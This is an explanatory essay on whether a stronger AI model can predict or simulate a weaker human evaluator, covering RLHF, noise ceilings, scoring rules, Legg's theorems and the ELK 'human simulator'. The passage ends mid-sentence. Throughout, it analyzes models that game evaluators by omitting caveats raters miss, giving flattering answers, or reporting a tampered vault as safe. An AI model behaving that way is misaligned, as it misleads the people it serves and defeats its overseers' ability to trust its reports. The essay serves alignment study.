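# Whether a More Capable AI Model Can Fully Simulate a Weaker Human Evaluator

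## What it would mean to simulate an evaluator

Companies train language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly on human approval. People judge a model's answers, and training shifts the model toward the kinds of answers they rated well. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. An evaluator is a person whose judgments are used to train or test a model, and evaluators often know less about the subject than the model does. If the model can predict how an evaluator will judge an answer, including the evaluator's mistakes, it can learn to write what the evaluator will approve instead of what is right. It therefore matters in practice how well a more capable model can "simulate" a less capable person, though the word can refer to several different abilities.

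The standard procedure, as Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues describe it in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), has three stages. Evaluators compare pairs of responses and say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences. The developers then fine-tune the language model to earn high scores from the reward model, which stands in for the evaluators. Other methods, such as direct preference optimization, do without a reward model and adjust the language model on the comparisons themselves. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook, points out that the chosen answer is often only better than the one beside it, and both may be wrong. The usual statistical core, which he sets out in *Lecture 8* of the accompanying course, is the Bradley–Terry formula of 1952. It gives each response a score r and puts the probability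 that people prefer A to B at

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If people choose A 70% of the time, the two scores should lie about 0.85 apart. Truth does not appear in the formula.

Suppose a rater compares two summaries of a technical report on a water filter. Summary A reads smoothly and states that the filter removes 95% of lead. Summary B is drier but includes a condition from the report's appendix, that the filter removes this much only at low flow. B is the better summary, but the rater doesn't read the appendix and prefers A. If the model can predict judgments like hers, training will reward it for omitting such conditions, even when it has identified them.

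Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, express this gap as a formula. They describe an outcome by its features, each present to some degree, and suppose that the evaluator attaches a value to each feature. The outcome's real worth is the sum of value times actual degree, and its score is the sum of value times the degree the evaluator believes. The difference, value × (believed − actual) summed over the features, is what a model can gain without doing better work. In one of their cases, a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People watching on video sometimes mistook a hand in front of the ball for a hand holding it, and rewarded it. The robot hand was in no sense more capable than the people watching, so a system can benefit from an evaluator's error without coming close to fully simulating the evaluator.

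### Prediction, emulation and role-play

A model might predict the rater's verdict, either as a definite choice of A or as a 70% probability that she will choose A. It might emulate her by reproducing the steps she takes to reach her verdict, such as reading both openings, liking the flow of A, and skipping the appendix. Or it might role-play her and say in the first person that A is clearer. People call all three simulation, but success at one is weak evidence of success at another. The "human simulator" in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge answers with what a human observer would believe, which it could in principle do by prediction or by emulation.

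Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, a study of what it would take to copy a brain in software, distinguish simulation from emulation. They describe a system by its internal state, the rule that updates the state, and its outputs. A second system simulates the first if the same inputs lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if it also uses the same update rule, though its states may be labeled differently. How detailed the copy must be depends on its purpose. For a rater, it would be enough to copy the steps of her reasoning, without copying her neurons.

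Two systems can produce the same results through very different processes. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines*, Rmus, Hardy and colleagues (2026) gave 30 short tasks, most of them from cognitive psychology, to 97 people and to agents built on three leading models of 2025. On 13 tasks, the agents' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the people's. A classifier given only those scores could barely tell the two groups apart (an AUC of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). A classifier given traces of how they did the tasks, such as how they responded to a loss, reached 0.88. Training smaller models directly on such traces made them much more like people on the same task, but on other tasks it had little advantage over simply imitating human choices. Three of the four authors work at Proof of Human, a human-verification company, and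 sorting cards is very different from reading a report, but the gap between 0.55 and 0.88 is still wide.

A predictor can also do well by relying on a person's earlier choices, even if it couldn't produce similar choices by itself. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes predicting a person's next choice from the record of earlier ones from generating the whole sequence unaided. In one example, a player chooses between two options, one of which pays out more often until the odds suddenly reverse. The rule "same choice as last time" correctly predicts an attentive player on most turns and misses only the switch. Playing alone, the rule tends to keep choosing the same option and never adapts. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on human choices from 160 experiments, had a similar weakness. In one game from its training set, people explore more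 when they have more turns left. Centaur predicted their choices about as well as a purpose-built psychological model but did not reproduce this pattern when it played alone. Similarly, a predictor of the rater could do well for months with the rule "she picks the smoother summary", but the rule would give no prediction when both summaries are equally smooth.

When a model role-plays an evaluator, its own knowledge can slip into the part, since the model is, in one sense, far more powerful than the character it produces (*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, 2023). *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) separates prompts that tell a model to respond *as* a persona from prompts that have it respond *about* one. A model told to be the rater may notice the missing condition and choose B, while the same model may correctly say A when asked what the rater would choose.

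### Whose judgment

A simulation can target people in general, a group, one person, or one person on one occasion. Fully predicting people in general means correctly predicting, for every pair of summaries, the share of people who would choose A. For a group, such as raters without engineering training, it means predicting the share within that group. For one person, it means predicting the probability that she would choose A if she judged the pair repeatedly with no memory of having seen it. For one person on one occasion, it means predicting the choice she makes that time, which depends on what she is thinking at that moment.

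Full emulation requires more in each case. Only an individual has a chain of reasoning to copy, so emulating a population would require emulating many individuals in the right proportions. In a full role-play, the model would have to answer using only one person's knowledge, with the same gaps.

A model that predicts how people respond on average can appear to predict how a particular person would respond. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) tested whether models could fill in personality questionnaires as particular people would. Low average error was poor evidence that they could, because in many set-ups the models stayed close to what people typically answer. For training, though, predicting the average may be what matters. A reward model fitted to the pooled verdicts of many raters rewards whatever those raters approve of on average, so a model can get high reward without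 knowing how any particular rater judges.

### Error, idiosyncrasy, noise and hidden information

The rater overlooks conditions in appendices whenever a summary reads well. This is a systematic error, a mistake an evaluator makes repeatedly in the same kind of case, and it is also a blind spot if she is unaware of it. She marks down any summary with bullet points, which raters of similar background do not mind. This is an idiosyncrasy, a stable way in which one person's judgments differ from those of similar people. Her judgments also contain noise. When she sees the same pair in March and again in April, she sometimes changes her choice, and nothing the model has access to explains why. Finally, she may have hidden information, such as an engineer's own summary that her employer gave her to check against and that the model never sees.

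Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, split rating error along similar lines. In their basic model,

label = truth + item error + rater error + occasion error.

Item error comes from material that misleads even careful raters. Rater error comes from lasting traits, such as a lack of medical training, and occasion error comes from fatigue, distraction and the like. A predictor with enough data can learn item error and rater error. The categories overlap in one place, because one rater's idiosyncrasy may be a matter of taste, as with the bullet points, or a systematic error.

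Some of what is called noise in human ratings is predictable. Olivier Sibony, co-author of the book *Noise*, told McKinsey Quarterly that only about a quarter of a performance rating relates to actual performance and the rest is noise, in which he includes the consistent generosity of some raters. That definition is reasonable for an employer who wants fair ratings, but consistent generosity is among the easiest things for a model that predicts ratings to learn.

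Noise in the narrower sense also depends on what the predictor can see. Ghafouri and colleagues consider a rater who picks A over B in 75% of contexts. She may weakly prefer A, have no preference, or be reacting to surface wording or to which response came first. If the order drives her choice and the model knows the order, this part of her variation is no longer noise. Some noise still remains. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023), on the labeling of toxic comments, reports that a rater shown the same borderline comment repeatedly will not necessarily label it the same way.

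Hidden information is different because it need not make the rater inconsistent. If she has read the engineer's summary and the model has not, she might choose B every time while the model keeps predicting A. Asking her twice would not reveal that the model is missing information, because she would give the same answer both times.

### The noise ceiling

Suppose a rater prefers A to B on 70% of repeated viewings, and the model cannot observe anything that distinguishes one viewing from another. The model's best strategy is to predict A every time, which will be right 70% of the time. No predictor, however capable, can exceed this limit, which is called the noise ceiling. The ceiling is higher than the rate at which the rater agrees with herself, because two viewings give the same verdict with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

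Sandberg and Bostrom allow an emulation to diverge from its original through noise, as long as it stays within the range the original might have produced. If the rater chooses A 70% of the time, a perfect emulation would also choose A on 70% of its runs, but independently of her, so it would match her verdict only 58% of the time. A program that always answers A would match her verdict 70% of the time, which makes it more accurate than the perfect emulation.

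How often a rater repeats their own choices across many pairs gives only a range for the highest accuracy a simulator could reach. A rater who repeats 58% of their choices might have a 70% chance of picking one particular response in every pair, in which case a simulator could predict at most 70% of their choices on average. Another rater with the same 58% rate might be certain about 16% of the pairs and choose at random on the rest, which would limit the simulator to 58%. Real raters are also far from certain. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people preferred the same response again in 68% of comparisons repeated after three days.

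Now suppose there are two equally common kinds of rater, one that chooses A 90% of the time and another that chooses A 30% of the time. Across the population, A wins 60% of verdicts, so a model that only has information about the whole population does best by always predicting A, and is right 60% of the time. A model that can identify the kind of rater predicts A for the first and B for the second, and is right 90% and 70% of the time, or 80% on average. The remaining 20% is noise. Improving from 60% to 80% requires information about the individual rater, and a more intelligent model can't make that improvement if it has no evidence of which kind of rater it faces.

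Published ceilings do not all measure the same thing. *Testing the limits of natural language models for predicting human language judgments* (2022) had ten people judge each set of sentence pairs. It calculated a lower bound on the ceiling by predicting each person's judgments from the majority of the other nine, and an upper bound by including the person's own vote. These bounds apply to a model that gives the same answer for everyone. With the two kinds of rater above, a majority vote among many raters would settle on A and score 60%, while a model with information about each rater could score 80%. For ratings on a scale, the limit applies to correlation. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) explains that no predictor can correlate with a set of ratings more strongly than the square root of their reliability. If 64% of the variance in the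 ratings is signal, the highest possible correlation is 0.8.

Studies of digital twins, language models that answer as one particular person from data about that person, often use a different benchmark: human test–retest consistency, or how consistently people answer when asked the same questions again. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that one set of twins reached 71.7% accuracy, about 87.7% of this benchmark. Test–retest consistency is usually below the noise ceiling and never above it, so the ratio usually overstates how close the model comes to that ceiling.

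### Scoring verdicts and scoring probabilities

Accuracy checks only whether the likelier verdict came out on top. The alternative is to have the model state a probability and to penalize its distance from what happened. The Brier score does this by squaring the distance. If the rater chooses A with probability p and the model states q, the expected penalty is

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second part is noise, which no forecaster can remove. The first part disappears only when the model states the true probability. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) proves that giving honest probabilities is also the best policy under the logarithmic score, up to a small cut-off at the extremes. Without the cut-off, the penalty for a confident wrong prediction has no upper limit. For the two kinds of rater described earlier, the scores are as follows.

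| What the model states | Accuracy | Brier penalty (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| A for everyone, with certainty | 60% | 0.40 |
| A for everyone, at 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| A for one kind and B for the other, with certainty | 80% | 0.20 |
| A at 90% for one kind and at 30% for the other | 80% | 0.15 |

Accuracy may not reflect a model's knowledge of individual evaluators at all. Suppose half the evaluators choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 60% of the time. The best guess is A for everyone, so a model that can tell the two groups apart scores the same 75% as one that can't. Its Brier penalty is lower, though, at 0.165 against 0.1875. For a related reason, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) aims to match the fraction of raters who voted each way instead of maximizing accuracy. A handful of weak reward models together matched those fractions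 better than any single model that always sides with the majority could. In practice, accuracy and calibration often improve together. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models with higher benchmark accuracy also tended to give better-calibrated probabilities, though the correlation was not perfect.

A model in training can earn more reward if it can estimate how likely the evaluator is to prefer each draft. If one draft of the filter summary would beat a rival's summary on 70% of viewings and another would beat it on 55%, an accuracy test would count both as wins and show no difference between them. A model that can tell 70% from 55% can submit the draft that is more likely to win.

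## The theoretical case that a stronger model can simulate a weaker judge

The belief that a capable model could reproduce a less capable person's judgments starts from the idea of a universal machine, a computer that takes a description of any other machine, along with that machine's input, and produces the same output that machine would. A laptop does this when it runs games written for a 1980s console. The extra computation is modest. In the standard theory, which treats a computer as a simple device that reads and writes on tapes, a universal machine can reproduce T steps of another machine in about T × log T steps, times a constant that depends on the other machine but not on its input. For a million steps, the logarithm (base 2) is about 20.

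A machine with less computing time cannot, in general, simulate a machine with more. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which Hartmanis and Stearns proved in 1965. It establishes that machines with enough extra time can solve some problems that no machine with less time can solve. The machine with less time may still predict what the other will do in particular cases. For example, predicting that a supercomputer will beat a beginner at chess does not require a supercomputer.

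If a person's judgment is a computation, a model with far more computing power than that computation uses could run it. The person's mistakes wouldn't prevent this, because a program with a bug is as easy to run as one without.

But a universal machine needs the other machine's program, whereas a model in training receives only some of a rater's verdicts and a great deal of text by and about people in general. Suppose the rater of the water-filter summaries could be shown 1,000 pairs and has judged 200 of them. There are 2^800 ways to fill in the remaining verdicts, and all of them fit the record equally well. More computing power alone does not narrow them down. The model also needs some expectation about which patterns are likely in a person, such as a liking for smooth prose.

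### Learning the program from its output

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, worked out how complex a predictor must be when it has only the output to learn from. He considers endless sequences of 0s and 1s, which could stand for a rater's choices of A or B. A predictor reads the sequence so far and guesses the next symbol. It "learns to predict" a sequence if, after some point, it never guesses wrong again. Legg allows it unlimited time, memory and data. The complexity of a sequence, written K, is the length of the shortest program that generates it, and the complexity of a predictor is the length of the shortest program that implements it.

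His theorem is that, for every n, any predictor p that learns to predict all computable sequences of complexity at most n has a complexity greater than n, up to a constant c that does not depend on n:

K(p) > n − c.

He also proves that the bound is nearly tight, because some predictor succeeds with a complexity only O(log n) greater than n.

For any predictor, the proof constructs an endless sequence in which each symbol is the opposite of the predictor's guess, so the predictor is always wrong. A program can generate this sequence by running the predictor and flipping each guess, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. If the predictor can correctly predict every sequence of complexity up to n, this sequence must have complexity above n, and so must the predictor, up to an additive constant.

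A model need not be more complex than each person it predicts. The theorem concerns predictors that can learn every sequence up to some complexity. For any single computable sequence, Legg shows that there is a predictor about as complex as the sequence, namely one with the generating program built in. Sometimes a much simpler predictor is enough. If a sequence begins with a long random string and then consists of zeros forever, its complexity can be arbitrarily high, yet a predictor that always guesses 0 will learn it. Similarly, a rater can be a very complicated person whose verdicts nearly always follow a simple rule, such as "pick the smoother summary".

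A judge could in theory defeat any model by working out what it will predict and choosing the other option, which is how Legg's contrary sequence is generated. To do that unaided, she would have to run the model in her head. Legg notes that his results carry over to measures of complexity that count computing time, because flipping a prediction takes almost no computation. Producing the contrary sequence therefore takes about as much computation as producing the predictions. A judge much weaker than the model cannot do that much computation, so she could only be contrary if someone showed her the prediction first.

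Legg also describes one short, fixed predictor that learns any sequence whose generator, beyond some point, always writes its first n symbols in fewer than 2^n steps. After n symbols, this predictor runs every program of up to n bits for 2^(n+1) steps each, keeps those that reproduce the symbols seen so far, and follows the first on the list. Human judgment soon falls well within the 2^n limit, which doubles with each symbol. So if a rater's verdicts follow a fixed program, this kind of search would eventually predict them without being given the program. The search is impractical, however, because after 100 verdicts it already takes about 2^202 steps, or 6 × 10^60, and Legg gives no limit on how many verdicts it would need before the mistakes stop. Real training uses methods that need far less computation, and they might find something quite different from the rater's program.

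### The SmartVault

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked what training on human answers would produce in a model that already knows more than the people answering. Their example is an AI that operates the SmartVault, a building that guards a diamond with many sensors and mechanical devices. The AI's core is a predictor that takes the camera's video so far and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People judge which predicted videos look good, and the AI carries out the actions that lead to those. Some series of actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might swap the diamond for a fake, or put a false picture in front of the camera, and the predicted video would still look fine.

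The predictor must in some sense represent the tampering, since otherwise it could not predict what a tampered camera would show. So the developers add a second output, the reporter, which has access to the predictor's internal workings and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer, and hope it will also answer honestly in harder cases.

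To analyze this, Christiano and colleagues suppose that the AI and the human each reason with a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a network of variables, with arrows showing which variables depend on which others. A reasoner who has observed some of the variables can use it to work out the probable values of the rest. The two nets contain different variables. The AI's net might have a variable for every position in space, recording what is there. The human's might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the SmartVault" and "in a robber's pack".

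A reporter that is a direct translator goes through the positions the AI has inferred, finds the diamond, and sets the human variable to match. A human simulator ignores almost everything the AI has inferred. It takes only the actions and the two parts of the video, predicts what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as the answer. The table shows how the two would answer in four cases.

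| Case | Truth | Human label | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training: an ordinary day | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| Training: an obvious theft | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| Training: a theft the person misses | Stolen | Safe | Stolen | Safe |
| Later: a theft behind a false picture | Stolen | None | Stolen | Safe |

If the training data contain only cases like the first two, both reporters answer every question correctly, so training favors neither. Adding cases like the third makes training favor the simulator, which is the wrong reporter. If people mislabel 20 of 10,000 cases in a way that follows from how they see the world, the translator is marked wrong on those 20 and the simulator on none.

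Christiano and colleagues nonetheless think mislabeled data is the easier problem. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that some other answer is clearly better. They could also find the few labels that pull the reporter toward simulation and check them again, or train an AI critic to point out how a person might be wrong. Training the critic should be feasible if the system can predict both the truth and the human's verdict, which is the same ability that makes the simulator possible. But Christiano and colleagues say that if the translator takes 10,000 examples to learn, the error rate should be well below one in 10,000, and for a billion examples they mention one in a billion. People who compare two chatbot answers in a hurry make errors far more often than that.

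Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved formal versions of this argument in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. In one of their examples, an agent learns from an engineer's labels to say whether computer code is correct. They call an agent "robustly capable" if it earns the highest possible expected score under every change in its environment. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable agent is an "evaluation simulator", which answers with whatever the evaluator would believe. A second theorem applies when the engineer labels all the training code correctly but would miss subtler bugs later. In that case, training *may* still produce an evaluation simulator, unless the training method favors honest agents over equally capable dishonest ones.

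The first theorem follows largely from its definition of capability. An agent with the best possible score must match the evaluator wherever the evaluator is predictably wrong, because an honest answer would lose points there. Friedl and colleagues thus show what perfect optimization leads to, but a theorem of this kind cannot show how close a real model comes to it, or how many of an evaluator's mistakes are "learnable" from the data the model has. They also assume that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so the theorem does not address the mismatch between the two Bayes nets.

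### Why copying people may be simpler

When two reporters fit the data equally well, simplicity may determine which one training produces. Developers can deliberately favor simpler solutions, for instance by penalizing large weights in the network. At first this seems to help the translator, because it only has to map each human concept to the AI's terms, while the simulator must contain the human's whole picture of the world.

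Christiano and colleagues argue that the simulator can become shorter than the translator as the AI grows. The simulator consists of the human's net, a procedure for drawing inferences in it, and a way of extracting the video from the predictor. Its length depends on how complicated the human's model is, which doesn't change when developers build a bigger AI. The translator's length depends on how much the AI's model differs from the human's. Suppose the question is how many people are in the room. If the AI represents the room as a set of solid objects, a short rule can count them. If it represents the room as molecules, atoms, or fields, the rule needs another layer of translation at each finer level.

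Their worked example uses the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to three simple rules. The AI reasons about individual cells. The people see only the number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and think in terms of objects, such as one of size 5 that moves diagonally. To report where an object is, the translator must store its exact pattern of cells. If the objects contained five million cells instead of five, the stored pattern would be a million times longer, but the people's rules for how objects behave would grow much less, so at some size the simulator becomes a shorter program than the translator.

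Christiano and colleagues offer this as a possibility, not a forecast. They reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely. They also note that the physical world has only finite complexity, so the translator cannot grow forever. The translator may also need less computing time, because it can reuse inferences the predictor has already made, whereas the simulator has to reason through the human's net to answer even a single question. They found using this difference in computing time the most hopeful of the simple remedies, though they also describe cases in which it fails.

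Christiano had set out the comparison in symbols earlier that year. In *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* (2021), q is a question and ω is an observation, such as a video. For the human, s is a possible course of events, P gives its probability, and O(s) is what a person would observe if it happened. The same letters with a prime belong to the AI, and c translates the AI's description of events into the human's. The two ways of answering are

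HumanAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, P(s | O(s) = ω))

IntendedAnswer(q, ω) = Answer(q, c(P′(s′ | O′(s′) = ω))).

The first formula requires P and O, the human's own model, and the second requires c. If someone has hacked the camera, the AI's model may represent the hack, and c will carry that information over, while the first formula gives whatever answer the video suggests. Christiano thinks it plausible that P and O are simpler to specify than c, even in an AI that has no other use for a model of people. But he notes that specifying c already determines much of the human's model, so the length of c might be offset by a shorter specification of that model, and he calls the whole argument shaky.

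The case for the simulator looks stronger if the AI already has good models of people for other reasons, as a system trained on much of the internet probably does. Christiano illustrated this, also in 2021, with made-up numbers. In his example, the AI's model of the world takes a trillion bits to write down. An "intended head", a component that translates this model into honest answers, takes 10,000 bits because it must specify what human words mean. An "instrumental head", which predicts what the people making the training data would answer, takes only 1,000 bits because the world model already includes those people, and the head only has to specify where their answers appear in it.

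| | World model | Head | Total in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answers | 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,000 | 1,000,000,010,000 |
| Predicted human answers | 1,000,000,000,000 | 1,000 | 1,000,000,001,000 |

The totals differ by less than one part in a hundred million. But the usual way to express a preference for simplicity is to halve a program's prior probability for every extra bit, and under that rule the 9,000-bit difference makes the second program's prior probability 2^9000 times as high.

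Christiano's possible remedy was to fix both heads and half of the world model first, then fill in the other half, including everything about people, under the condition that the two heads agree on a set of reliable answers. Very few possible descriptions of people would meet that condition. If only one in 2^10,000 does, the condition saves 10,000 bits, and the honest program with both heads now takes a trillion plus 1,000 bits to specify, the same as its rival. By his own account, this would at best remove the simulator's advantage.

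The whole count depends on the world model containing good models of people. Without them, the instrumental head would have to describe human reasoning from scratch, and 1,000 bits would describe little of it. A stronger model probably does have better models of people, so capability helps the simulator most at this step. Researchers can check this step by testing how well models predict human judgments. It is also uncertain whether neural network training follows anything like a count of bits. Christiano and colleagues write that it is not obvious which of the two reporters training would find.

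### Simulators that do not reason like people

The phrase "human simulator" suggests a model that acts out a person's thoughts in order to please them. *Clarifying what ELK is trying to achieve*, a forum post about the 2021 report on "eliciting latent knowledge" (ELK), argues that neither the imitation nor the motive is essential. The essential feature is that the reporter works out its answers from the video instead of looking them up in the predictor. It can reason as people do, but other methods can give correct answers to every question people can answer. According to the post, a model trained on perfect labels would probably learn "just figure out the answer" sooner than "predict what humans think", because the second adds a step. The more human biases show in the labels, the more likely the model is to learn the second.

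To exploit a human evaluator's mistakes, a reporter needs information about them. A reporter trained only on correct labels will still get questions wrong when they are too hard for it, but there is no particular reason for its mistakes to match people's. It can learn about people's mistakes from faulty labels or from other sources, such as the many texts in which people make errors and describe each other's.

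A simulator may also reason better than the person while sharing the person's concepts. Christiano and colleagues imagine a camera with a hundred software flaws that a human could think of. Someone watching the video may consider three of them and find no sign of tampering. A reporter that reasons thoroughly with human concepts would check all hundred, but it would still miss a trick based on physics that no human knows. Christiano and colleagues introduce this reporter to show that labels from a person who planned the tampering would not rule out every simulator.

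Which of these simulators a model resembles depends on who supplies the labels. For the rater who skips appendices, a model that reasoned thoroughly with her concepts would make the wrong prediction, because it would read the appendix, notice that the filter works only at low flow, and prefer summary B. Training on her labels therefore favors a model that accounts for her haste, while training on labels from careful engineers favors one that reads the appendix and shares only the blind spots that careful engineers have.

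Developers also could not reliably detect a simulator by its likeness to human thinking. In 2022 the Alignment Research Center, the nonprofit behind the 2021 report, offered prizes for solutions and received 197 proposals. One group of entrants suggested penalizing any reporter whose inner workings would help someone predict human behavior. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* counters with a simulator so scrambled inside that nobody could adapt it to any other task. Scrambling adds some length, but if simulation is much simpler than translation, the scrambled simulator is still simpler. The center did not expect the two kinds of reporter to stay neatly separate in practice. For a proposal to compress the predictor's internal state before the reporter sees it, the center expected the best compressor to use something like translation in some places and something more like imitation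 in others.

### Predicting errors and making them

GPTs, the models behind ChatGPT, begin their training by predicting the next piece of text in a vast collection of human writing. In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) replied to the many people who had concluded that such a model could never become more capable than the people who wrote the text. He argued that predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers with their prime factors. The writer picks 89 and 97, multiplies them, and types "8,633 = 89 × 97". A model that has read as far as the equals sign must factor 8,633 to predict what comes next. With much longer primes, factoring the product becomes enormously harder, while multiplying them stays easy.

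He makes the same point about mistakes. Making a mistake takes no special ability, but predicting which mistakes a particular person will make requires detailed knowledge of that person. An actress who knew someone that well could play them, errors included, without being error-prone herself. He concludes that the task GPTs train on is harder than being human. As an extreme case, he imagines a mind that hears someone invent three nonsense words and assigns a 20% probability to the one they say next.

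Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, agreed in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that text prediction keeps rewarding ability beyond the human level, but he rejected the reasoning. Human brains also try to predict what their senses will tell them, and doing so perfectly is as unlimited a task as a GPT's. (The blog Astral Codex Ten later made the same comparison in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*.) Kulveit argued that what a system learns depends on its limits, because it has to use its finite computation where this reduces its errors most. He therefore distinguishes systematic human errors from random ones. The simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to emulate the process that produces it. He compares random errors to lottery numbers, which a bounded mind would not waste effort predicting. A mind that could guess the fourth nonsense word would need so much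 data and computation that he places it beyond superintelligence and treats it as a thought experiment.

A later reviewer of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* distinguished two claims in it. The stronger claim is that GPTs' task is harder than the task of being a human, which the reviewer thought false because the human task has no upper limit either. The weaker claim is that being an actual human is not enough to do a GPT's task well. The reviewer accepted this claim and took it to be what Yudkowsky defended in the discussion. The weaker claim is the relevant one for simulating an evaluator, and it makes simulation look harder. A smarter model still has to learn a person's errors, and that learning competes with other uses of the model's capacity.

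Kulveit's point about economy also suggests which errors a model would learn first. When a model trains on general text, one rater's habit of skipping appendices affects almost none of its predictions. When it trains on her approval, the habit affects its reward every time a summary could leave out an awkward condition. The same reviewer remarked that the abilities of a model trained only to predict human text had become an academic question by 2024, because developers now add RLHF and other methods. RLHF rewards a model for people's approval rather than for predicting them, so predicting them increases its reward only where it helps the model gain their approval.

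Christiano, commenting on the same post, asked a different question: whether a model does its most useful thinking *in order to* predict people's words, or *via* those predictions, by going through the steps a person would take. He proposed testing this by asking a model to predict how a news story will turn out, and separately asking it to predict a person thinking through the story step by step. If the second gives better forecasts, part of the model's ability comes from reproducing human steps that work for the model for the same reason they work for people. He expected the answer to be "in order to" in the limit of very great ability. But he thought AI would transform the world well before that limit, so the answer for models before then has to come from experiment.

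He also doubted that the difficulty of a task reveals much about a system that performs it imperfectly. If you could see your opponent's move in rock-paper-scissors in advance, but only in encrypted form, perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program could win a third of its games without doing so. Likewise, predicting a rater perfectly would take great insight into her, but a model with a decent score may have none.

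A model that does its task by predicting people might follow the rater's steps itself, skip the appendix as she does, and leave the condition out of its summaries because it never considered it. A model that predicts her using its own separate reasoning could identify the condition, predict that she won't notice its absence, and deliberately omit it. Both models' summaries would please her, so her ratings alone would not distinguish them.

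### What the theory leaves to experiment

Some of these steps can be shown without experiments. If a fixed program produces a person's verdicts, a larger machine can run that program and reproduce the verdicts, including the mistaken ones, and Legg's search would eventually learn to predict them. Correct labels cannot distinguish a reporter that copies human beliefs from one that reports what the model has worked out. If a model can learn an evaluator's mistakes, the highest-scoring policy repeats them.

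It is an empirical question whether training with a realistic budget and number of judgments finds a good model of the evaluator, and whether such a model is simpler than honest translation inside an actual network. Researchers at OpenAI have tested one part of this by checking whether strong models imitate the errors of a weaker model that labels their training data. It is also unclear how much of the evaluator a system needs to capture. The SmartVault arguments concern a reporter that gives the human answer to every question. But to exploit the rater's failure to check appendices, a model only needs to learn that she doesn't check them, which it could pick up from a modest number of her verdicts without learning anything resembling her program.

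The theory also simplifies the evaluator. Legg's main results concern sequences without randomness. Christiano and colleagues assume, in much of their analysis, that all people reason with the same Bayes net, and treat "the human" as an informal combination of everyone who supplies labels. Real evaluators differ from one another, change their minds about the same item, and sometimes have information the model cannot access.

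## Theoretical objections from noise, individuality and hidden information

Even a model that could simulate the rater's reasoning step by step would lack some of the information that determines her verdicts. It can't predict what will distract her this afternoon, may have data on few of her earlier choices, and lacks the engineer's summary that her employer gave her. These gaps make her harder to predict, but a model can often benefit from an evaluator's mistakes without predicting her well.

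### Noise

Suppose a model can answer a question honestly or in a way that flatters the person asking. Evaluators approve the honest answer 62% of the time and the flattering one 70% of the time, and nothing the model can observe explains the variation. Because of the noise ceiling, no model can reliably predict a single verdict, but a model that seeks approval needs only the averages. If it always gives the flattering answer, it can expect 700 approvals per 1,000 answers instead of 620. Chance typically moves each total by about 15, which is rarely enough to erase a gap of 80.

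*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, a 2011 introduction to the theory of prediction, states the general rule that when chance affects rewards and an agent has unlimited tries, the best strategy is to pick the action with the highest expected reward. That action may not be the one that suits the most likely outcome. If a patient has a 10% chance of cancer, "no cancer" is the more likely diagnosis, but a doctor should still order further tests if missing a cancer is 100 times as bad as testing a healthy person.

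An evaluator can use the same arithmetic against flattery. Suppose she detects 2% of flattering answers and deducts the reward of four approvals each time. The expected reward for a flattering answer then falls from 0.70 to 0.70 − 0.02 × 4 = 0.62, the same as for an honest one, even though her verdicts are still noisy.

Noise slows learning. To detect which of two kinds of answer does better, the model needs about 280 verdicts on each kind before an eight-point gap is twice its standard error, and nearly 19,000 for a one-point gap. Noise can therefore hide an evaluator's mistakes if they are rare or benefit the model little, but not a habit that affects thousands of judgments.

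Adding more noise on purpose would not help much. If the evaluator reversed a quarter of her verdicts at random, the approval rates would become 56% and 60%. Flattery would still get more approval, and the model would need about four times as many verdicts to learn the same things from her, including which honest answers are better.

### Individuality

Idiosyncrasies are predictable in principle, but a model with information only about people in general has to learn them from the evaluator's own verdicts. There is a mathematical limit on how much this initial lack of information can add to its prediction loss. The limit applies to loss under the logarithmic score, where a predictor loses −log₂ p bits when an outcome it gave probability p occurs. It loses 1 bit if it gave the actual verdict a 50% probability, and 2 bits if it gave that verdict 25%.

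Suppose every person belongs to one of a number of types, and each type gives a probability for each verdict in light of the earlier ones. The model starts with a weight w for each type, which says how common it takes that type to be. Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, analyzes a predictor that averages over all the types, known as a Bayesian mixture. It gives a whole sequence of verdicts x the probability

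ξ(x) = w₁ν₁(x) + w₂ν₂(x) + …,

where ν₁(x) is the probability that the first type gives the sequence, and so on. No term is negative, so the sum is at least as large as any one of its terms. If the person belongs to type k, then

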